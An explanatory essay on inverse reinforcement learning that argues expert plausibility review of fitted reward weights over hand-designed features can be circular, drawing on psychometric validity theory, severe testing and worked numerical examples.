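# Hand-designed reward features and the circularity of expert plausibility review

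## Fitting a reward to chosen features and asking an expert whether it looks right

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a taxi driver choosing roads, a doctor adjusting a ventilator or a pilot on final approach. A researcher uses the record to fit a reward function, which assigns each situation a number according to how good it is for that agent. The fitted reward can be used to predict the agent's choices, to train a machine for the same task or to explain what the agent cares about. If it is used as an explanation, researchers need to check that it is correct. One common check is to show the reward to a person who knows the task and ask whether it looks right.

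In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal and derived three algorithms for picking one. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Studies that show an expert a reward tend to use far fewer quantities, in a list short enough to read.

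### States, features and weights

In reinforcement learning, a state describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's lane and its distance from the nearest vehicle. An action is something the agent can do next. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the reward gives each state a number. The agent aims for a high total reward over time. Usually, a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest total for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it the best available, or close to it.

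In principle the reward could be any function of the state, and no realistic amount of data would pin such a function down. Researchers therefore restrict the search. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on what has become the standard restriction, a weighted sum:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The symbol φ(s) stands for a list of k reward features, which are measurable quantities such as blood pressure or distance to the kerb. The features are hand-designed if people choose and define them before any fitting. Each feature has a fitted weight, and these weights, written w, determine how much each feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward.

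Abbeel and Ng could list what a driver attends to, such as following distance, the kerb, pedestrians and a reasonable speed. But although they drove competently, they did not believe they could write down the weights that trade these things off. So the designers supply the features φ and fit the weights w to data. This form is still in use, for instance in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).

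### How the fit works

Once the features are fixed, a whole policy shrinks to k numbers, its feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ]

Each entry of μ(π) is the discounted total of one feature that the policy π collects on average. For a feature that equals 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, the entry measures how much time the policy spends in the right lane. Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected total reward of a policy is w·μ(π), and nothing else about the policy affects it.

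This is why matching feature expectations is enough for imitation. Suppose a learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of those of the expert's policy π_E. Then, for any weights of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces a learner that does about as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, without knowing what that reward is. It repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list, stopping when the margin has fallen to ε. The guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm need not recover the expert's actual weights.

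Many policies, and mixtures of policies, can match the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the earlier method had no rule for choosing among them. They chose the probability distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those matching the observed feature counts, so that it assumes as little else as possible. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a path ζ is then proportional to exp(w·f_ζ), where f_ζ is the total of each feature along the path. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. For actions with random outcomes, they used an approximation. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the later version that handles these cases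 properly.

Fitting means choosing the weights w, the only learned parameters, to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the expected counts under the current weights. The procedure therefore raises a weight when the agent collected more of that feature than the model predicted, lowers it when the agent collected less, and stops when the observed and expected counts match.

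### Two routes, two features

Take an invented commuter with two ways to work, and a reward with two features: minutes of driving and turns across oncoming traffic.

| Route | Minutes | Turns across traffic | Share of mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 6 | 20% |
| Ring road | 26 | 2 | 80% |

With both weights at zero, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one half, and so expects 23 minutes and 4 turns on an average morning. The commuter's actual averages are 24.8 minutes and 2.8 turns. The gaps are +1.8 and −1.2, so the first step of the fit pushes the weight on minutes up and the weight on turns down. It stops once the model gives the ring road odds of four to one, which requires

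6·w(minutes) − 4·w(turns) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

A fit that starts from zero gives weights of about +0.16 for minutes and −0.11 for turns, which would mean that the commuter enjoys time in the car. Weights of about −0.10 for minutes and −0.50 for turns satisfy the same equation, and they describe someone who dislikes driving and dislikes turning more. Most people would accept the second pair and question the first, although the recorded mornings support both equally well.

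More varied data can determine both weights. Suppose that on Saturdays the commuter chooses between two roads with the same number of turns, one of them three minutes quicker, and takes the quicker road 60% of the time. The weight on minutes must then be about −0.14, which puts the weight on turns at about −0.55. These weights imply that the commuter will accept roughly four extra minutes to avoid one turn, and an expert can have an opinion about whether that is plausible.

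### Many rewards for one behaviour

The ambiguity in the commuter example came from having too little data. Another kind, called non-identifiability, remains however much data is collected, because many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well.

The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. It makes all policies equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. The maximum-entropy model avoids this case because zero weights predict an even split between the two routes, whereas the commuter took one route four times as often as the other.

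The ambiguity from rescaling is harder to remove. Multiplying every weight by ten does not change which route is best. In the maximum-entropy model, a larger reward also makes choices more consistent, so the data can determine the scale, but only because the model assumes a fixed amount of randomness in advance. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, notes that a rescaled reward can produce the same behaviour if the noise is changed to match. A weight's size is therefore meaningful only relative to the other weights, and only if the reader knows the units of each feature.

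*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a less obvious way to change a reward without changing the best policy, called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. With no discounting, the additions over a whole journey sum to Φ at the destination minus Φ at the start, which is the same for every route. If the commuter gained ten points on reaching a bridge and lost them on leaving it, they would have no reason to drive differently, but a map of the reward would show a bonus at the bridge and a penalty just beyond it. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping and positive rescaling can alter the best policy.

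For an agent whose choices follow the softmax rule, the step-by-step counterpart of the path formula above, shaping accounts for essentially all of the ambiguity in the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, with known dynamics and a known discount factor, behaviour identifies the reward up to a potential that depends on the state, and credits this theorem to work by Magnac and Thesmar and by Cao and colleagues. The theorem assumes complete knowledge of the agent's policy. With real records, as Gleave and Toyer note, compatible rewards can also differ in states the expert never visited, and there the difference may change which action is best.

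How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats ambiguity as harmless when all the rewards compatible with the data give the same result downstream. By that standard, a machine that only has to choose the commuter's route can tolerate shaping. Shaping is more of a problem for a person who reads the reward as an account of what the commuter values, because it changes the account without changing the behaviour.

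### No true reward to compare with

In a simulation, researchers can at least measure the error in a fitted reward, because they wrote the true reward themselves. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2020) reports such a test on simulated treatment decisions. The simulated expert followed reward weights of −0.3 and −0.7, and the researchers ran each fitting method ten times to see which recovered them. A method that ignored the patient's history failed to recover the weights.

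In real applications, the true reward is unknown. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, review the available measures of accuracy. Measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true one requires knowing the true one. So does their preferred measure, the value lost by following the learned policy, because that value is calculated from the true reward. In medicine, the reward is also hard to specify. According to *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, an explicit reward would depend on clinicians' personal experience, which varies, and even where people can define its components, it remains unclear how to trade them off. In an example from aviation, Chen, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare a pilot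 who descends steadily at 700 feet a minute with one who varies between 400 and 1,000. Neither triggers an alarm in the usual monitoring. The quality of their flying plainly differs, but there is no ground-truth label for it.

Researchers sometimes construct a reward to compare with the fitted one. In a rehabilitation study of patients with spinal cord injuries, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (2017), the team computed an "ideal reward" based on how closely each movement followed the direction the clinicians had instructed, and correlated the fitted reward with it. The team used the correlation to score the patient's recovery. If used to test the fitted reward, it would have compared that reward with what the clinicians asked for, which may differ from what the patient was trying to do.

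### The plausibility review

More often the comparison is informal. In a plausibility review, also called a face-validity check, researchers ask a domain expert, such as an intensive-care doctor, a training captain or a traffic engineer, whether a fitted reward looks right. In the simplest version, the researchers review the reward themselves.

The form of the reward determines what the reviewer sees. A linear reward over a short list of features can be shown as a table of weights. For a continuous quantity such as blood pressure, a curve of reward against the measured value shows the preferred range. When the states are places, a heat map or cost map colours each place by its reward. Some researchers convert the weights into familiar units. Ziebart and colleagues, who worked with taxi routes, charted the cost of each kind of turn and road in seconds. Chen and colleagues describe their linear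 weights as "inspectable by domain experts" and report 1.6 times as much weight on lateral and speed stability as on vertical stability. The reviewer judges whether the weights have the right signs and whether their order of importance agrees with good practice. In a more demanding review, the reviewer also checks whether anything is missing.

Abbeel and Ng supply an early example of the lightest version. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the paper lists the fitted weights for six of the fifteen features, with the comment that the values "generally make intuitive sense". Two of the five styles, with the weights rounded, look like this:

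| Feature | "Nice" style | "Middle lane" style |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | −0.077 | 0.009 |
| Off road, left | −0.044 | −0.011 |
| Left lane | 0.008 | −0.277 |
| Middle lane | 0.008 | 0.813 |
| Right lane | 0.032 | −0.510 |
| Off road, right | −0.004 | −0.015 |

The "nice" driver was meant to avoid collisions above all, and to prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road. The weights follow that order, though the middle and left lanes barely differ. The "middle lane" driver was meant to stay in the middle and ignore the other cars. Its largest weight is on the middle lane, as expected, but the right lane is penalized far more than driving off the road and nearly twice as much as the left lane. The demonstrator never drove off the road or in either outer lane during the two minutes, so the demonstration gives no basis for ranking them. A reader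 who checks only the middle-lane weight will be satisfied, but might not be after reading the others.

The "nice" column is easy to approve. The people who approved it had also chosen the fifteen features and written the description of the style, and one of them had done the driving. An outside expert would have had no part in that work, but would probably hold much the same beliefs about what good driving involves. If neither would have objected to weights that were wrong but still looked like good driving, it is hard to see how their approval is evidence that the reward is right.

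## The circularity argument, premise by premise

The doubt about the "nice" driver applies to any plausibility review in which the reviewer and the designers think alike. The argument has four steps:

1. Designers choose reward features that they already believe matter to the agent.
2. The reviewer holds the same beliefs, through similar training or because the designers asked the reviewer which features to use.
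3. Most of the weights that the fit could return would look plausible to someone with those beliefs, and the reviewer or the designers would explain away the rest.
4. The reviewer is therefore nearly as likely to approve a wrong reward as a right one, so an approval is weak evidence that the reward is right.

No published work appears to make the whole circularity argument about inverse reinforcement learning. The version here combines observations from that field with older work on psychological tests and statistical evidence. A reward counts as right if its weights match the agent's actual priorities in sign and relative size.

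### What an approval is worth

The value of an approval depends on how often the reviewer approves right rewards and how often the same reviewer approves wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of an approval compares the two:

L = P(approval | reward is right) / P(approval | reward is wrong)

By Bayes' theorem, an approval multiplies by L the odds that the reward is right. If a reader starts at even odds and the reviewer approves 90% of right rewards and 80% of wrong ones, L is 1.125 and an approval raises the reader's belief from 50% to 53%. If the reviewer approves only 20% of wrong rewards, L is 4.5 and belief rises to 82%. The table extends these invented figures, keeping the approval rate for right rewards at 90%.

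| Wrong rewards approved | L | Belief after approval | Belief after objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 53% | 33% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 11% |
| 5% | 18 | 95% | 10% |

A review is circular if L is close to 1 because the reviewer shares the assumption under test with the designers. A reviewer who approves every reward out of politeness also has an L of 1, but replacing them with a blunter colleague who has the same training would fix that problem and not circularity. Since L can take any value, circularity is a matter of degree, and no row of the table marks where it begins.

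In the 80% row, an objection changes belief much more than an approval does. A largely circular review can therefore still be worth holding because it might produce an objection, although at even odds only 15% of such reviews would.

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. Matching one approval with an L of 4.5 would take thirteen independent approvals with an L of 1.125. Reviewers who trained in the same way are not independent, because if one of them approves a wrong reward, the others probably will too.

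A high starting belief can also make a weak review look informative. A reader who was already 80% confident will be 82% confident after an approval with an L of 1.125. The reader who started at even odds reached the same 82%, but after a much better review.

### Face validity, construct validity and severe testing

Psychologists have argued about this kind of check since at least the 1940s, because they too try to measure things that nobody can observe directly. They say a test has face validity when it appears to measure the right thing. *Face Validity* (Popham, 1990), a chapter on tests for schoolteachers, defines the term as the perceived legitimacy of a test for its intended use and treats it as more political than technical. Whether a test has face validity doesn't establish whether it supports valid conclusions.

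Popham's best example is a state that asked teachers who wanted promotion to submit a portfolio of lesson plans, classroom tests and exercises. Outsiders thought this was an obviously sensible way to assess teaching. The teachers' union then pressed officials into publishing the detailed scoring criteria, and every applicant assembled a portfolio to match them. So many applicants received top scores that nobody could learn anything about them from the results. A feature list written to match the reviewer's idea of good practice creates a similar problem.

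Popham also reports C. I. Mosier's 1947 case for face validity. Mosier argued that a candidate who fails an odd-looking civil service exam will blame the exam, and that courts and legislatures are more easily impressed by appearances than by correlation coefficients. Hospitals and airlines might likewise refuse to use a reward that their staff find bizarre. But *Challenging the notion of face validity* (Newfields, 2002) quotes Mosier's warning that the idea is "glib and comforting" to people who lack the time, resources or competence to establish validity in any other way.

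Nevo's *Face Validity Revisited* (1985) presents data suggesting that face validity can be measured reliably, so expert reviewers may well agree with one another that a reward looks right. But people with the same training might be expected to agree even if the reward were wrong.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe better evidence that a test measures a construct. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists suppose people have and that shows only indirectly in their behavior. No single outcome settles whether a test measures it, so psychologists need a theory, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, that links the construct to things people can observe. They must then check the theory's predictions.

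In their example, scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures ambition, the scores should also correlate with social class and career aims. If they don't, it is fairly safe to drop ambition as an explanation.

A fitted reward is a construct in this sense, since it attributes priorities to an agent based on its behaviour. An expert's opinion of the reward is another measurement, and it may be no better than the fit. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist whose ratings are used to validate a test of "compulsive rigidity". The psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to trust that observation more than the test.

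Researchers who evaluate AI systems have recently taken up these ideas, because benchmark scores are supposed to reflect abilities such as reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) distinguish face validity from content validity, which requires a test to cover all the important aspects of what it measures. They also describe checks on whether scores correlate with those of similar tests and not with those of dissimilar ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies such checks to 56 benchmarks, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks to support its claim that evidence of construct validity is generally lacking. For a fitted reward, a reviewer tests face validity by asking whether the weights look right, and content validity by asking whether the feature list omits something the agent cares about. A reviewer who helped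 write the list is badly placed to answer the second question.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has turned the underlying suspicion into a general requirement on evidence. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for the result of a method that is practically guaranteed to find agreement with a claim and has little or no ability to find flaws in it. One of her examples is a Duke University model that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient. It led to trials that more than 100 patients signed up for. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers had removed over half of the samples and kept those that fitted the model best in validation. When researchers elsewhere kept the training and test data apart, the model predicted no better than chance.

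Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, splits the requirement into two conditions. The claim must agree with the data, and it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. A circular review can satisfy the first condition but not the second.

A control experiment can show whether a check is able to fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites work by Adebayo and colleagues on methods for explaining neural networks. If a method gives the same explanation after the network's weights are randomized, it has explained nothing about the network. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports a similar control. The team learned a reward from 1-to-5 quality scores for each patient's course of treatment, and found that it correlated with outcomes such as mortality. When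 they shuffled the scores among patients and learned new rewards, the correlations were weak and inconsistent, all below 0.12 in size, so the original check could have failed. The equivalent in a plausibility review would be to show the expert a reward fitted to shuffled data and see whether the expert approved that too.

### Designers choose features they believe in

The claim about designers mostly describes normal practice. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) assumes that the learner either knows the features or selects them. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) lists several works with manually designed features and comments that designing a reward that matches an expert's true intent is hard. A designer limited to ten features has little reason to include a quantity they think is irrelevant.

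Not every list expresses a belief about the agent, however. Some quantities are included only because a sensor recorded them, and designers can leave the choice to an algorithm. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) note that nobody knows in general which features are good. They generate candidate features by taking polynomials of the state variables, such as squares and products, then select among them by how each feature's expected total correlates with the probability of a trajectory. An expert reviewing the result would see features that nobody had singled out in advance.

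This weakens the premise without removing it, because somebody still chose the state variables that go into the polynomials, and the algorithm cannot select a quantity that nobody recorded. Designers who prefer a short list of their own can weaken the premise with less effort by including a few features they expect to be irrelevant. A large weight on one of those would be a warning that something had gone wrong. If the designers believe in every feature on the list, a large weight on any of them will look like confirmation.

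### The reviewer shares the beliefs

An intensive-care doctor who reviews a reward for ventilator settings has probably read the same textbooks as the doctor who advised on the features. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), people judge the steps behind an AI system's answer by comparing them with the steps they already believe are correct, whether or not the system is correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the system's actual reasoning, and they consider it dangerous to conflate the two. A reviewer who finds that a table of reward weights matches good medical practice has judged its plausibility.

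A fair reply is that experts often share beliefs because they are true. Doctors agree that very low blood pressure is dangerous because patients die of it. A reward that agrees with sound medical knowledge seems better supported than one that contradicts it.

But this medical knowledge concerns what is good for patients, whereas the fitted reward is a claim about what certain doctors were trying to achieve when they made the recorded decisions. A shortage of beds, habit or fear of blame may have influenced those decisions, and a textbook account of good care would include none of them. Where the medical knowledge is relevant to the doctors' aims, the designers have already used it to choose the features. It therefore gives some reason for confidence in the reward before the review begins, and a reviewer who repeats it adds no new reason.

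A reviewer who shared none of the designers' beliefs would not help either. Cronbach and Meehl point out that public validation of a test is impossible unless its users accept substantially the same theory. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test of aggressiveness works can persuade the first that it does not. Similarly, a reviewer has to know what a ventilator setting does before they can interpret the weight on it.

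The overlap that matters is therefore agreement on the particular assumption the review is supposed to test, which is narrower than a shared education. A nurse who watched the recorded doctors at work may accept all of the designers' physiology and still know that the doctors tended to change the settings just before a shift ended. Experts also differ, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that people explain the same decision in different ways, particularly when the task is ambiguous. The premise is true of only some reviewers, and designers have some choice over whom they ask.

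### Almost any result would pass

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nearly all the weights a fit could return would look plausible. If the commuter with two routes to work dislikes both driving and turning, the weekday records are compatible with any exchange rate above one and a half minutes per turn. Weights of −0.693 for minutes and −1.386 for turns imply two minutes per turn, while weights of −0.053 and −0.427 imply about eight and fit the weekdays equally well.

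A traffic engineer would probably accept either pair, since both have the expected signs and order. But the two pairs lead to opposite predictions about whether the commuter would drive an extra five minutes to avoid one turn. Based on the Saturday records, the true rate is about four, so both pairs are wrong.

When a weight does look odd, someone can usually explain it. Cronbach and Meehl write that when a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor. Similarly, when a fitted reward looks odd, the fault may lie in the weights, the expert's picture of the agent, or the records. The odd weights in Abbeel and Ng's "middle lane" style are easy to attribute to the records, because the driver never left the middle lane. That explanation is correct, but it would have fit almost any weights on the outer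 lanes.

Sometimes the expert is wrong and the surprising measurement is right. Cronbach and Meehl observe that a rising column of mercury does not look like a measure of heat. At first people could check the thermometer only against their own sense of hot and cold. But it proved so much more regular than that sense, giving nearly the same melting point for different samples of a material, that people came to trust it instead. Intelligence tests likewise gained acceptance because they agreed with teachers. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement.

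A strange weight might therefore be a discovery about the agent, and a reviewer who explains it may be right to do so. But Cronbach and Meehl say that an investigator who changes a theory to fit an awkward result must test the new version on fresh data. "Rationalization is not construct validation," they write. Suppose a reviewer explains a strange weight by saying that the doctors were short of beds. If so, the doctors should have made different decisions on quiet days, which someone can check. If nobody does, the explanation only protects the reward from the objection.

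Surprising truths also affect the other half of the likelihood ratio. Suppose experts approve 80% of wrong rewards, because these resemble the textbook, but only 60% of right ones, because real practice departs from it. L is then 0.75, and an approval should lower a reader's belief from 50% to 43%. Such a review does more harm than no review unless the reader knows about the bias and corrects for it.

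Whether most results would pass review depends on the feature list, the data and the reviewer. Reviewers sometimes object, so the premise needs to be checked case by case.

### Which wrong rewards count

The conclusion compares a right reward with a wrong one, but a reward can be wrong in many ways, and the value of L depends on which of them the comparison includes. Mayo makes a similar objection to likelihood ratios in general. She borrows an example from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers that compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the second hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first is infinite. But that swan barely helps rule out the possibility that 30% or 60% of swans are white.

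The same thing can happen in a plausibility review. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a reward is right, a 25% chance that it is absurd and rewards a driver for collisions, and a 25% chance that it is wrong but looks plausible. The reviewer would have a 90% chance of approving the right reward, a 5% chance of approving the absurd one, and an 85% chance of approving the wrong one that looks plausible.

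| Reward | Before the review | After an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 67% |
| Wrong and absurd | 25% | 2% |
| Wrong but respectable | 25% | 31% |

The overall L of 2 also looks reasonable, but the approval has made the respectable error more probable and has removed only a reward that an ordinary record of careful driving would have excluded anyway. The denominator should therefore cover only wrong rewards that the fit could have returned from the data, each weighted by its probability.

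Mayo's other complaint is that a likelihood ratio can ignore how an investigator arrived at a result. Suppose designers show an expert a reward, hear an objection, revise the feature list and try again. If the expert would approve half of all wrong rewards and judges each one independently, the chance that at least one of three wrong rewards is approved is 7 in 8. A paper that describes only the last round will make the review look much stricter than it was. To prevent this, L has to be calculated from the chance that the whole procedure, including revisions, ends in an approval.

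Van Dongen and colleagues disagree with Mayo about whether a test's severity should affect how evidence is assessed once the data are in. The argument about circular review does not depend on who is right, because both sides have a reason to measure the chance of approving a wrong reward. That chance is one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, and it is also the error rate that Mayo would ask for.

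### Prior knowledge, confirmation bias and theory-laden observation

The argument is compatible with using expert knowledge in the fit. A researcher with limited data may reasonably restrict the features or favour weights that experts consider likely. Statisticians call this regularisation, and it amounts to stating a prior belief and letting the data revise it.

It is a mistake to count the expert's belief again as a finding. If expert knowledge justifies odds of four to one that the reward is right, a reader should be 80% confident. Treating the expert's later approval as an independent reason of the same strength would raise the odds to sixteen to one, or 94%, even though nobody had learned anything new.

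Circularity also differs from confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing beliefs. *From Plausible to Actionable* suggests that people may be more likely to accept an AI system's explanation of itself when it matches their expectations. Confirmation bias is a fault in how a person weighs evidence, and a careful reviewer can resist it. But even a careful reviewer can give a circular review if the designers already knew everything the reviewer knows about the agent and built it into the features. Such a reviewer needs new information, for example about decisions the designers never saw.

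It is widely accepted that all observation depends on theory. Mayo rejects the idea that data are simply "given", since people select and interpret them, and adds that an investigator can sometimes use the same data to arrive at a claim and to test it stringently. A sceptic might conclude that every test is therefore circular, but a result can still go against the theory it depends on. Anyone who reads a thermometer relies on a belief about how mercury expands, yet the melting points could still have come out differently every time.

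## How much the feature list settles before any data arrive

The circularity argument depends on how many of the rewards that fitting could produce would pass expert review. Designers determine much of this when they write the feature list, before anyone has looked at the agent's behaviour.

### What the designers fix

A fit can return only rewards that the listed features can express. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give the example of an agent that moves left or right along a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert heads for the right-hand end and then moves back and forth between the two best cells. The learner has one feature, for whether the agent is in the middle cell. An agent that headed left and alternated between the two worst cells would spend just as much time in the middle,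 so the learner cannot tell the two apart, and no weight on that feature could express a preference for right over left.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, even if a more flexible formula, such as a neural network, replaces a weighted sum of those features.

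Designers also choose the direction in which they code each feature. A driver who keeps well back from other cars has a positive weight on distance and a negative weight on closeness. Either coding is harmless if the reviewer reads the label. But once designers have coded every feature so that more of it should be worse, they can easily go on to forbid weights of the other sign. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, did this for practical reasons in an experiment with a robot arm. They gave each of three penalties a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 and then scaled the weights to a standard length. This left 19 possible rewards, none of which had a weight with the wrong sign for a reviewer to find.

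Thresholds have a similar effect. One feature in that experiment penalized the arm for coming within a set distance of a laptop and had no effect beyond that distance, so no weight on it can express a preference between two positions farther away. If a medical feature records only whether blood pressure is below 65, the fitted reward will change at 65 even if the doctors became concerned at 75, and a reviewer who learned the 65 threshold will find that change familiar.

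The size of a weight depends on its feature's units, so researchers often standardize by dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the data. But then the weight depends on the sample as well as the agent. A driver may care a great deal about ice, but ice would get a small standardized weight if the roads in the data were nearly always dry.

Some fits include a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and pushes weak ones to exactly zero. By choosing the penalty's strength, designers roughly determine how many features the reviewer will see. The choice of units also matters, because measuring driving time in hours instead of minutes makes its weight, and therefore its penalty, 60 times larger. When two features rise and fall together, the penalty may keep one and drop the other, so the reviewer sees a simpler account of the agent than the data support.

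### Counting the signs

Suppose a reward has five features, and the reviewer checks only whether each weight has the expected sign. If a wrong reward's signs were random, all five would look right one time in 2⁵ = 32. For a reviewer who approves every right reward, the likelihood ratio of an approval would then be 32, meaning that a right reward is 32 times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. If the designers had already fixed the signs as expected, every wrong reward would be approved too, and the ratio would be 1.

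Fits to real data fall between these two cases. Almost any method will give a driver who never hits anything a negative weight on collisions, even if the other weights are badly wrong. A feature that the agent barely cares about may get either sign. Correlated features can also make the signs depend on one another, which leaves fewer than five independent chances for a surprising sign. The table shows results for independent signs, each with the same chance of looking right under a wrong reward.

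| Chance that each sign looks right | Chance that all five do | L |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 32 |
| 70% | 17% | 5.9 |
| 80% | 33% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 59% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

A lenient reviewer weakens the check further. If the reviewer will explain away one odd sign, six of the 32 combinations pass instead of one, and L falls from 32 to 5.3. In the 90% row, the same leniency reduces L from 1.7 to 1.1.

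The value of an expert's review depends heavily on whether the signs of the feature weights were free to vary. In clinical data some free signs come out reversed, as the next section describes, and an expert reviewing such a fit may well object. A paper that reports an expert's approval should therefore state which signs the designers constrained.

### Good variables with arbitrary weights

If the signs of the weights are settled, the data determine only their sizes. Psychologists have studied how much the sizes matter in a related problem, predicting an outcome from a short list of measurements. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model proper if its weights were chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, and improper otherwise.

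Dawes and his colleague Corrigan had built improper models for five earlier studies. They standardized the variables and chose the sign of each weight in advance so that each variable would count in the right direction. Then they drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times per study. They also tried weighting every variable equally. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcome, along with the results for human judges who had made the same predictions. The figures for judges and random weights are averages.

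| Prediction | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted, tested on new cases | Best possible in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
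| Value assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every study. Equal weights did better still, and they beat the fitted weights in three of the four studies that tested on new cases. The exception was the psychiatric study. Dawes says that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 observations per variable before they beat equal ones. The psychiatric study had about 78 (861 patients and 11 variables), while the grade predictions had only nine (90 students and ten variables).

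Changing the sizes of the weights makes little difference because the predictions stay similar. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though they weight different variables more heavily. Changing a sign does far more damage, since X + 2Y and X − 2Y have a correlation of −0.60. Dawes says the best weights lie on a "flat maximum", where nearby weights do almost as well.

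According to Dawes, such crude models work because experts are good at choosing and coding variables but bad at combining them. In a study by Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did. The columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, describes expertise as "smuggled into the choice of variables".

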